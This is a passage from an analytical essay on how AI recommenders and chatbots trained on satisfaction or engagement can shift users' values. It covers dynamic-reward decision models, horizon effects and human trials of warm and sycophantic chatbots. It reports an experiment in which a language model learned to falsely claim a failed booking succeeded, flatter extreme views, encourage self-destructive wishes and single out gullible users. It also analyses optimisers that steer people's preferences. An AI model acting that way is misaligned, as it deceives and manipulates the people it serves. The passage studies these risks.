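Losing that warning matters more if, as Nguyen argues, people often can't easily see what a simplified value leaves out. He calls this problem value collapse. According to the abstract in the University of Oslo's *C. Thi Nguyen* (2022), values direct attention, so a very explicit value firmly limits what a person is willing to investigate. It also makes the question of what matters seem settled. He thinks playful and aesthetic attitudes avoid this, because people who hold them expect to keep discovering what is worth caring about.

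Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that people rarely describe their values correctly at the first attempt, so they depend on noticing mistakes and revising. She calls this capacity "error metabolism", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An explicit value weakens this capacity by drawing attention away from evidence that the value is incomplete. For example, a reader who decides that only Greek mythology is worth reading, and reads nothing else, won't find out that she would have loved magical realism.

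Nguyen is mainly concerned with the closed-minded attitude that explicit values encourage, while Ammann is mainly concerned with damage to people's ability to direct their own development, which she thinks can wrong them. Ammann also applies the argument to AI. A manager reading job applications may realise halfway through that the firm needs something missing from its criteria. A program that scores applications against those criteria will pass over the applicants who would have prompted that thought, and will do so more consistently than a manager could. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a user's existing values could keep the user from hobbies that would have changed those values.

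Value collapse is a plausible account of how people get stuck, but neither version includes a measurement of how much attention narrows or for how long. Ammann allows that writing a value down doesn't always have this effect, and that people might find ways to strengthen error correction at the same time. A written value can even draw attention to what it omits, as when someone reads a mission statement and asks why it leaves out the customers.

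### An assistant that supplies quests

Suppose a developer scores an assistant by its user's weekly answers to the five presence statements. The user is a retired teacher who has spent six years writing a history of the local canal. He also visits his brother every month, although they get on badly. His presence score is 18 out of 35. He isn't sure he will finish the book, and he doubts anyone will read it.

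The assistant offers him quests. He joins a group that clears litter from the towpath, with a map that turns green as they go. He takes up Italian, with a daily target and a partner who can see whether he has met it. Each quest has a clear goal that he can reach within a week, and other people congratulate him when he does. After two months his score is 28. The towpath is cleaner, and he has made friends. Even on Wolf's account, his life may well have more meaning than before.

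In the third month he goes back to the canal book. He spends an afternoon with toll records and learns that a story everyone in town tells about the canal is probably false. A year earlier he would have been delighted. Now he notices that he has written nothing, that no one is waiting for the book, and that he can't say how much is left to do. The book used to absorb him because it was slow and kept surprising him, but by the standard he learned from the quests, it looks like a project that is going badly. He judges his visits to his brother the same way, because they have no goal and he never comes home feeling that he has succeeded. He puts the book away and lets the visits lapse. His score rises to 32 because he can now say without hesitation what his purpose is.

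The assistant never criticised the book or the brother, and it told him nothing false. He agreed to each quest, and his answers are sincere. But the standard by which he judges his projects (*v* in the notation) has changed. This differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, because his goal has moved towards the measure and he can't see any gap between them.

But he may be better off. He may have kept working on the book out of stubbornness and visited his brother out of guilt, and the quests may have shown him what enjoying himself was like. His score doesn't distinguish this from capture, but his reasons might. If he can still say what he loved about the archive and has decided that he loves the towpath group more, he has weighed the two. But if he can only say that the book wasn't getting anywhere, he has probably judged it by a standard that never suited it.

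### Metrics that help, and Edelman's alternative

A score can also help a person act on what she already cares about. Someone who has meant to exercise for ten years and finally does so because of a step counter has gained something, and Nguyen says value capture isn't always wrong. To use a proxy without being captured by it, he would aim for steps from day to day, then stop after a few months and ask whether he was happier and felt less clumsy. If not, he would choose another target. Some shared goals also need a common number, because countries can't cut carbon emissions together if each has its own idea of what counts.

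This defence depends on the review. The retired teacher could have stopped after two months and asked what the quests were for. But if the assistant prompts the review, words the questions and is scored on the answers, it can influence the review too.

The designer Joe Edelman argues for asking people what they find meaningful in particular situations and building for that, instead of for clicks or time spent. At CouchSurfing, a website that helps travellers stay with strangers, he worked on a measure that counted the good hours guests and hosts spent together and subtracted the time they spent on the site. An ordinary engagement metric would have counted that time as a success.

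In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman turn this into a procedure called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks a person how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when someone wants advice about an abortion. It then asks what she would pay attention to in order to make such a choice well, and drafts a card describing her answer. Other participants compare cards and say whether a person who moved from one card's value to the other's would have become wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt the process represented them well.

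For the retired teacher, a card might list moments when a document contradicts what everyone remembers. That explains why he loves the canal book much better than a score of 6 for "clear sense of purpose" does. It would also give an assistant guided by it a reason to ask about the toll records. The card comes from him and applies to one part of his life.

But a card is still an explicit statement of a value, so it could narrow his attention as a score does. He might also accept the chatbot's polished wording because that is easier than finding his own. Combining many people's cards could add another problem, which Nguyen calls value swamping. Nguyen once joined colleagues across his university in setting goals to defend the humanities. They agreed on targets for the number and racial diversity of staff. He would have liked to include creativity, but they had no way to track it over the years.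 The group chose its own targets and still left out the subtler aims. The 89.1% figure doesn't rule out these problems, because someone who had adopted the chatbot's version of her values would also feel well represented.

### How to tell whether elicitation avoids capture

A convincing test would have to follow people for months and record what they cared about before any chatbot helped them express it. Researchers could ask volunteers to describe in their own words what had mattered to them over the past month. They would then give everyone the same assistant, but it would elicit and use cards for only a randomly chosen half. Six months later everyone would write a new description, and readers who didn't know which group each person was in would compare it with the old one. If the cards replace what people find meaningful, those who had them should write descriptions that are shorter, closer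 to the wording of the cards and more like one another's. They should also have dropped more of their earlier concerns without being able to say why.

How people treat the cards would also be evidence. Nguyen's definition of value capture requires a person to adopt the outside version unmodified, so people who regularly rewrite or delete their cards probably don't meet it. Researchers could test for value collapse directly by showing each person a card that left out something she had stressed in her first description. If she noticed the omission as readily after six months as in the first week, the cards would not have narrowed her attention as value collapse would.

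The researchers would need to run the study twice, once with an assistant that only consults the cards and once with one trained to get high ratings on them. Good results from the first would not carry over to the second, because an assistant trained to raise ratings on the card about surprising documents could do so by finding the retired teacher better documents or by teaching him to be surprised by worse ones.

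## How a system that maximises satisfaction learns to change preferences

Premise 5 was that a strong optimiser finds the easier route to a high score. It will learn to change a person to raise its score only if the change does so within the period that training counts, and if the training method can find that strategy. Researchers can determine mathematically whether an objective rewards changing people, but evidence about which strategies training methods find comes mostly from simulations.

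### A decision problem in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays fixed, so researchers who use it to represent what a person wants are assuming that her wants won't change.

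Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- *S*, the states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in
- *A*, the system's actions
- *T*, a transition function that takes the current state, cognitive state and action, and gives the probability of each combination of next state and next cognitive state
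- *R*θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

A cognitive state is anything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. In the earlier notation, it covers both *b* and *v*, and *R*θ covers the whole path from events to the score. Carroll and colleagues combine these because existing methods for learning rewards from people can't separate them. If someone clicks on a misleading headline, such a method may infer that she prefers misleading headlines.

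Preference shaping enters through the transition function, which describes how actions change both the state and the person's cognitive state. In the quarrel between friends, the state might record whether the friend has come back, and the cognitive state whether the woman cares. Writing to the friend can change the state, while persuading the woman not to care changes only the cognitive state. An optimiser treats both as ways to reach a high-scoring situation.

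The designer could count the woman's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and return to the ordinary model, but would still have to decide who scores each step. Suppose the assistant spends an evening belittling her friend. She would give that evening a low score now and perhaps a high one next year, and the ordinary model doesn't specify which score to use.

### Influence and the inaction baseline

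To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare against how her cognitive states would develop under a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences her if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* optimal policy influences her, so there is no such incentive if even one optimal policy does not.

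A system can influence people by keeping their preferences the same. A teenager might lose interest in horror films by seventeen if left alone, so a recommender that sustains his interest has influenced him.

The baseline is hard to identify in practice. A video site can't do nothing, because it has to show its visitors something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also measures changes in preference against a reference policy, suggests minimal intervention as the reference in some contexts, but the designer of a video site would still have to define minimal intervention.

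None of these definitions implies that influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer then has to decide which state to use when judging policies. If one policy is best according to every state, the designer can choose it without making that decision.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

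Their main example concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system does nothing, he stays as he naturally is, or goes back to it. His scores for one step are:

| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he has stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

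Suppose the designer chooses real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

total = *R*θ₀(step 0) + *R*θ₁(step 1) + *R*θ₂(step 2) + …

Maximising real-time reward looks fair because the person living through each moment gets to judge it. It is also close to what many companies do. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), the clicks, likes and viewing time that modern recommenders maximise all come from users as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement are in effect maximising real-time reward.

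Natural Bob judges the first piece of conspiracy content, which costs the system 100. Influenced Bob judges every later one, and each earns 100.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

The system does best by leaving Bob alone over one or two steps and by converting him over three or more. Each step after the third adds 90 to the advantage of converting him.

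A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the scores are right, Bob's total is higher as a conspiracy theorist, and a hedonist who thought the scores measured pleasure would have to agree that he was better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the scores assumes that those from before and after Bob's change are on the same scale, which is hard to establish. One could also argue that natural Bob should have given the first video a far lower score, since he objects to everything it leads to. But then influenced Bob could raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and the process would never end.

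In another of their examples, a person would rather be left alone in both her ordinary and altered states, so the situation isn't normatively ambiguous. In her ordinary state, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0. In the altered state, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system keeps her in the altered state because she scores both options higher there.

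This is a formal model of a person who has become easier to please. The numbers don't show whether she enjoys her life more in the altered state or just rates it more highly, because a cognitive state can include both. If she enjoys it more, a hedonist can defend the system even though she would always have chosen to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues think this consistent preference should settle the matter.

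They also show that exactly the same scores as Bob's can describe a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy content, but an objective that depends only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

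### What longer horizons do

A system's horizon is the number of steps its objective counts. Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive as the horizon grows, and Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible cognitive states, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a predictable result. The system can move her from her original cognitive state to the other by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach, and she can't return.

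Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step once she has changed than any policy that leaves her unchanged. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy under real-time reward changes her, because the reward lost in changing her is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same trade-off applies to him.

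The example of the woman with the weekly satisfaction score shows that the condition is easily met. Suppose the best the assistant can do without changing her values is to keep her rating at 7. Talking her out of valuing friendship would lower it to 4 for four weeks, then keep it at 8. Over *H* weeks, her ratings would add up to 16 + 8(*H* − 4) with persuasion and 7*H* if the assistant helped her without changing her values, so persuasion gives the higher total from week 17. If her rating afterwards were only 7.1, persuasion would still give the higher total from week 125.

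The theorem adds up rewards without discounting later ones, though many training methods do discount them. If each week counts for 5% less than the week before, the system loses about 11.1 points over the four bad weeks. Gaining an extra 0.1 every week afterwards adds only about 1.6, even if it lasts for ever, so persuasion lowers the total. Gaining an extra full point every week adds about 16.3, so persuasion raises it. Discounting therefore protects people from changes that benefit the system a little, but not from changes that benefit it a lot.

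A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained on single exchanges can't learn a plan that takes twenty conversations, because each training episode ends before the plan produces a reward.

### Why short horizons don't solve the problem

Making a system short-sighted, as these results might suggest, does not always stop it from changing its users. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, and she then gives lower rewards. A system that counts only the next step chooses clickbait and so changes her, while a system with a longer horizon accounts for the later losses and chooses the news.

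YouTube faced this choice on a large scale. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates YouTube's best-known shift to around 2011–2012, when it stopped optimising mainly for clicks and turned to watch time and session length. The company was also trying to make its advertising business work at scale, so concern for users may not have been the only motive. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects satisfaction better than clicks or promotes videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube later explored optimising over longer time horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that this could remove the incentive for clickbait but let a system learn how to addict people.

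No horizon is safe in every case. Carroll and colleagues construct one case in which influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones, and another in which it is optimal for every odd horizon but no even one. The second case is contrived, but it shows that neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon always helps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it chose them by predicted watch time for the whole session, which depends on what the system will recommend next. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, each new version learns which videos led to more watch time per session under the previous one, and chooses accordingly. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the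 policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real platforms may fall well short of that, since their users keep changing and accurate predictions are hard to make.

### When the final self is the judge

Another way to score a person's experience is to wait until the end and ask her to rate every step. Carroll and colleagues call this final reward, because the ratings come from her last cognitive state. It is appealing because people often understand events better in hindsight. A patient may hate a course of physiotherapy while it lasts and be right to praise it afterwards.

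Under final reward, the system can choose which version of Bob evaluates its actions. Real-time reward imposes a penalty of 100 for the first conspiracy video, because natural Bob judges it, but final reward imposes none. Even if the system acts only once, showing the video produces a Bob who scores the step at 100, while inaction leaves a Bob who scores it at 10. Over three steps, conversion yields 300 and inaction yields 30. Natural Bob's objections don't affect the total, so the objective doesn't limit what the system may do to him, as long as the final Bob approves.

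Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. During training, the assistant learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to keep to a diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

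The usual way of training chatbots partly resembles final reward. People read complete responses and say which they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that people would choose. Readers judge a response after it has affected them, so flattery, a confident tone or leaving out awkward facts can all make them more likely to choose it. Carroll and colleagues concede that calling this preference change is a stretch, since readers' views may shift only while they are reading. Asking someone how satisfied she is with the past year would be a clearer example, because a system could have spent that year changing how she would answer.

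They compare six further objectives, including one that lets the original self judge everything, and find drawbacks in all of them.

### Incentives and side effects

The clickbait system changes its user, but it gains only from her click, and her disillusionment lowers its score later. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive because every optimal policy for that horizon disillusions her. They deliberately chose a broad definition so that it would include harmful changes whether or not they raise the score. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and others counts an incentive only if the system could do better by setting the person's preferences directly, and under that narrower definition her disillusionment is a side effect.

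Nora Ammann and Micah Carroll discussed this distinction in the comments on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a post in Ammann's series on value change. The post draws on performative power, a measure Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022 of how far a firm can change the behaviour of the people who use its algorithm. A firm with little performative power can only predict its users from past data, but one with a lot can also steer them to make its predictions come true.

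Ammann argues that steering tends to make people more predictable, because firms profit from predictability. She cites studies that found recommendations became less diverse as popular items crowded out the rest. Similarly, an assistant that orders someone's dinner could improve its record by narrowing their tastes until they always want a burger and fries.

Carroll doubts that systems generally optimise for making people predictable. A system might gain from keeping someone's tastes changing, if each taste was easy to satisfy. And most recommenders pick the item a person is most likely to engage with now, so they can't optimise for how predictable she will be later. Clickbait may even make her harder to predict. He thinks the loss of diversity is mostly a side effect, much as television changed how people got their information without anyone planning it.

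Carroll worries more about influence that a system learns because it helps the system meet its objective. People are part of the environment that the system learns to change. He thinks performative power describes this kind of influence poorly, since it measures how far a firm can move people in a single step, while changing someone's values usually takes many. The concept also suggests that a greedy firm is to blame. He argues that a completely benevolent firm would have the same problem if it trained a system on a long-term objective and made a slight mistake in specifying which changes in people were acceptable.

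Ammann mostly agreed, but replied that the answer depends on what one counts as the optimiser. A recommender that optimises only for the next click doesn't choose items for how they will change people. But a company might test several versions and keep whichever brings people back most often. If one version happens to do this by narrowing their tastes, the company will select it. The narrowing, a side effect for the program alone, is then a means to a higher score for the company and the program together, even if nobody at the company knows why that version won.

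The distinction matters for what to expect as systems improve. If influence raises the score, better optimisation tends to produce more of it. A side effect has no such tendency and may go in any direction, but it can still be large. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a model in which no assistant gains anything from changing its user. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and draws her towards that estimate:

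*M* next = (1 − λ)*M* + λ*V*

change in *V* due to the assistant = α(*M* − *V*)

Here *V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's estimate, λ is how quickly the estimate updates, and α is how strongly the assistant affects her. Other terms cover her friends, random exploration, and what she learns from her surroundings.

Suppose her circumstances change so that values of 1 would suit her better than her present 0, and she closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. Without an assistant, and leaving out friends and exploration, she reaches 0.41 after five steps. With an assistant whose λ is 0.05 and α is 0.3, she reaches only 0.24, because the assistant keeps drawing her back towards its outdated estimate. Measured against the inaction baseline, the assistant has influenced her considerably by slowing her change.

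Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their equations and simulations that strong but static alignment can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if the values they share don't suit the world, so agreement can keep those values in place. The researchers assume, rather than test, that assistants draw people towards their past values. They also assume that one set of values is best for each group at any given time, which many philosophers would reject.

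### What simulated recommenders learned

Even if an objective rewards influence, a system may not learn to exercise it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would, given enough training, learn to adopt that behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the system adopts the behaviour. A recommender's developers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

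Krueger and colleagues first tested this with tasks simple enough to make the program's behaviour fairly clear. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for any single round is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round and so easier to predict. A program that uses this strategy makes a worse guess now to get an easier task later, instead of predicting each round as it comes.

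Programs given ordinary training did not cheat by making their own tasks easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now cheated, although the measure of success was the same. The selection step compared results over longer periods, so it could favour copies that had cheated. A company does much the same when it keeps whichever version of a system brings people back.

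They then simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shifted in response to what it showed them. With population-based training, interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The user base also changed more for the same level of performance. This need not involve preference shaping, because a platform can also improve its average performance by driving away people who are hard to please. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation. The experiment shows that a training method can increase such drift, but it provides no evidence about how easily real people's interests change.

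Two later studies used reinforcement learning, which counts future rewards directly. Carroll was the lead author of *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans wrote *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). In the exchange with Ammann, Carroll says both papers show that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have incentives to manipulate their users, sometimes by making them more predictable. The users in his 2022 experiments were also simulated. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether commercial recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

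### What language models learned from simulated feedback

A chatbot has more ways to affect a person than a recommender does, because it can write any text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models, which also rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

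The model started with safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it began learning harmful ways to earn approval, which became more extreme as training continued. When a booking failed, it told the user it had succeeded or tried to talk her out of the trip. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged self-destructive wishes in users who would reward it for doing so.

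In one experiment, only 2% of users were open to this kind of influence, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to recognise these users and treat them badly, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. After training, the models also often did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

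These results strongly support the claim that training on approval can teach a model to get approval by bad means. They are weaker evidence that it teaches a model to change what people value. The false booking changed what the user believed, *b* in the earlier notation. The political flattery and the encouragement in therapy exploited users' existing wishes and opinions. The case closest to changing values was a user who asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to play down the risks, and users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic. No conversation in the study lasted more than two turns, which is too short for the slow persuasion in the story of the quarrel.

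It is now practical to train language models on longer conversations with a rating at every turn. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that they didn't know of this being common practice, though it would come close to real-time reward. To make assistants better at long conversations, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that produce private thoughts and a numerical rating after each reply. Used as rewards for training over many turns, the ratings worked as well as those from a separate judging model and cut the computing needed by more than half. If the simulated user's standards can shift during a conversation, a system that maximises the sum of these ratings is in the same position as the one that served Bob.

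What such a system learns also depends on how closely simulated users resemble people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human users in conversations of several turns. Human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, and their sycophancy rose only slowly. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and became much more so from their first reply onwards. With human users, sycophancy on either side encouraged it on the other, whereas models became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. Training on simulated users could therefore exaggerate how readily people reward flattery and miss how a person and a chatbot gradually make each other more sycophantic.

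## What trials and usage data show about people who use AI

Evidence that AI systems change people has to come from studies of people, because a simulated user's standards shift only as far as a programmer lets them. Researchers have gathered much of this evidence since 2025, in trials lasting from a single conversation to about a month. People who use a chatbot may come to enjoy it, want it, judge their quarrels differently, feel better or worse, or care about different things. Any of these changes can occur without the others, and a study that can detect one may be unable to detect the rest.

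### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, how much a person enjoys an experience, from wanting, how strongly she is driven to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can keep going back to a machine he enjoys less and less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that looked for this separation in 3,534 British adults who talked to AI. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions after a month with no more conversations.

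The researchers used a steering vector to control how strongly the model sought a relationship with its user. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Adding the pattern made the model warm, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers varied the amount to create five versions for comparison. Users can often talk a model out of a manner set by written instructions, but participants could not easily do so here. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

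The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, statistically no difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
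| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared after four weeks, allowing for earlier intentions |

In the first row, which measures liking, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by 62%, but only about half of that came from people tiring of them. As people got used to both kinds of model, the warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while the cold models' ratings rose by slightly more.

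The last two rows measure wanting. The sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call "separation distress", grew while enjoyment of the warm models declined. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so some of it may be the ordinary sadness of an ending. Participants could also spend a little time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But participants weren't randomly assigned between trials, and on average the warm models didn't get more goodbyes than the cold ones.

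Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by their individual trends in liking and wanting the model. Both rose for 45%, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. They put everyone into one of four groups, so the 23% includes people whose feelings barely changed. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person wanted the model more but liked it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, they estimate one extra person for every 11.

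### What ratings and return visits reward

Developers usually train chatbots on the ratings people give in single conversations. In these trials, the warm models' lead was largest after one conversation, at 11 points, and had fallen to 4 points a month later. A developer who compared versions after one conversation might not have learned that the lead would shrink.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that this kind of training helps explain why chatbots have become more sociable. They tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The rise fits their explanation, but they did not test what caused it. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a steering strength of 0.28, where 1 was the warmest version in the trials. In those trials, engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5, and people found the warmest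 version less appealing.

A developer who learned that first impressions mislead might instead measure whether people come back. That would measure how much people want to use the model rather than how much they like it, and the warm models increased wanting too. If a model's score counts return visits, changing people's preferences so that they want more AI companionship raises the score. The trial doesn't show that this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers paid people to attend every session and measured only their intentions for the future.

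Someone who comes to want AI companionship more has changed her preferences, but not necessarily her values. She may want it more because she has learned what it offers. That explanation is less convincing for the people who wanted the model more but enjoyed it less.

Some beliefs also changed. People who had used warm models rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed and about 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious, although most still thought it was not. After a single conversation, ratings of whether AI really is conscious had not changed. Such a belief could later affect a person's values, since someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may decide she owes it something.

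### Advice and judgement

An AI system can also influence what people do without making them want to use it more. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They asked 2,302 British adults to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

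Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. But 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice from their conversation, so discussing a problem added only about 16 points. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

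These are people's own reports of what they did, and people can follow advice without changing their values. Someone who books a check-up because a chatbot suggested it may be acting on a long-standing concern for her health.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, yet donations did not differ between the groups. So an adviser can seem convincing without affecting what people do. But this was one kind of decision, and other designs have given different results. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence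 than unmatched ones on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews that study among other earlier work and reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. The trial recruited 992 people to discuss matters such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group's model had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. People's views of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. Asking AI for advice could also affect people's stated willingness to ask other people.

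All three groups used AI every day, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to make it more restrained.

Sycophantic models have had clearer effects on judgement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments that found effects after a single conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that people came away with more extreme political views, and Cheng and colleagues found that people became less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. In comments published by Stanford University (2026), Cheng worries that sycophantic advice makes it too easy to avoid friction with others, some of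 which is good for relationships.

In the story of the quarrel, an assistant that assured the woman she was entirely in the right would similarly change what she believed (*b* in the earlier notation). She might then not apologise, and so lose a friendship she valued as much as ever.

### Flattery and what people expect of their friends

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a trial that comes closer to measuring a change of standards. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either used no AI or had twelve conversations with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with users and supported their views, a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned users' reasoning. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

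People who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one. They rated them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent just as much time with other people, and they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a change in what people compare their friends with. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. An AI that always seems to understand may lead people to expect more understanding from everyone else.

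If that is right, the AI raised a standard (*v*) while the friends behaved as before, whereas the assistant in the quarrel lowered one. On the model that divides attainment by aspiration, these people's aspirations rose and their satisfaction fell, so an optimiser scored on satisfaction with life as a whole would score lower. A system scored on its own conversations would do well, since people found the sycophantic version more helpful and felt better after using it. But it would gain from the raised standard itself only if people who were disappointed in their friends turned to the AI more often.

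The evidence for a raised standard is indirect. The researchers measured social satisfaction, which they had listed as an exploratory measure, but did not ask what people expected of a friend. Users of the sycophantic version also did not feel significantly less understood by other people, as they might have if they had come to expect more understanding. Another possible explanation is that flattery made people think worse of those they had quarrelled with. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after one conversation, but they did not test it over three weeks.

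In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked users which version they preferred would probably have kept the sycophantic one.

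### Effects on wellbeing

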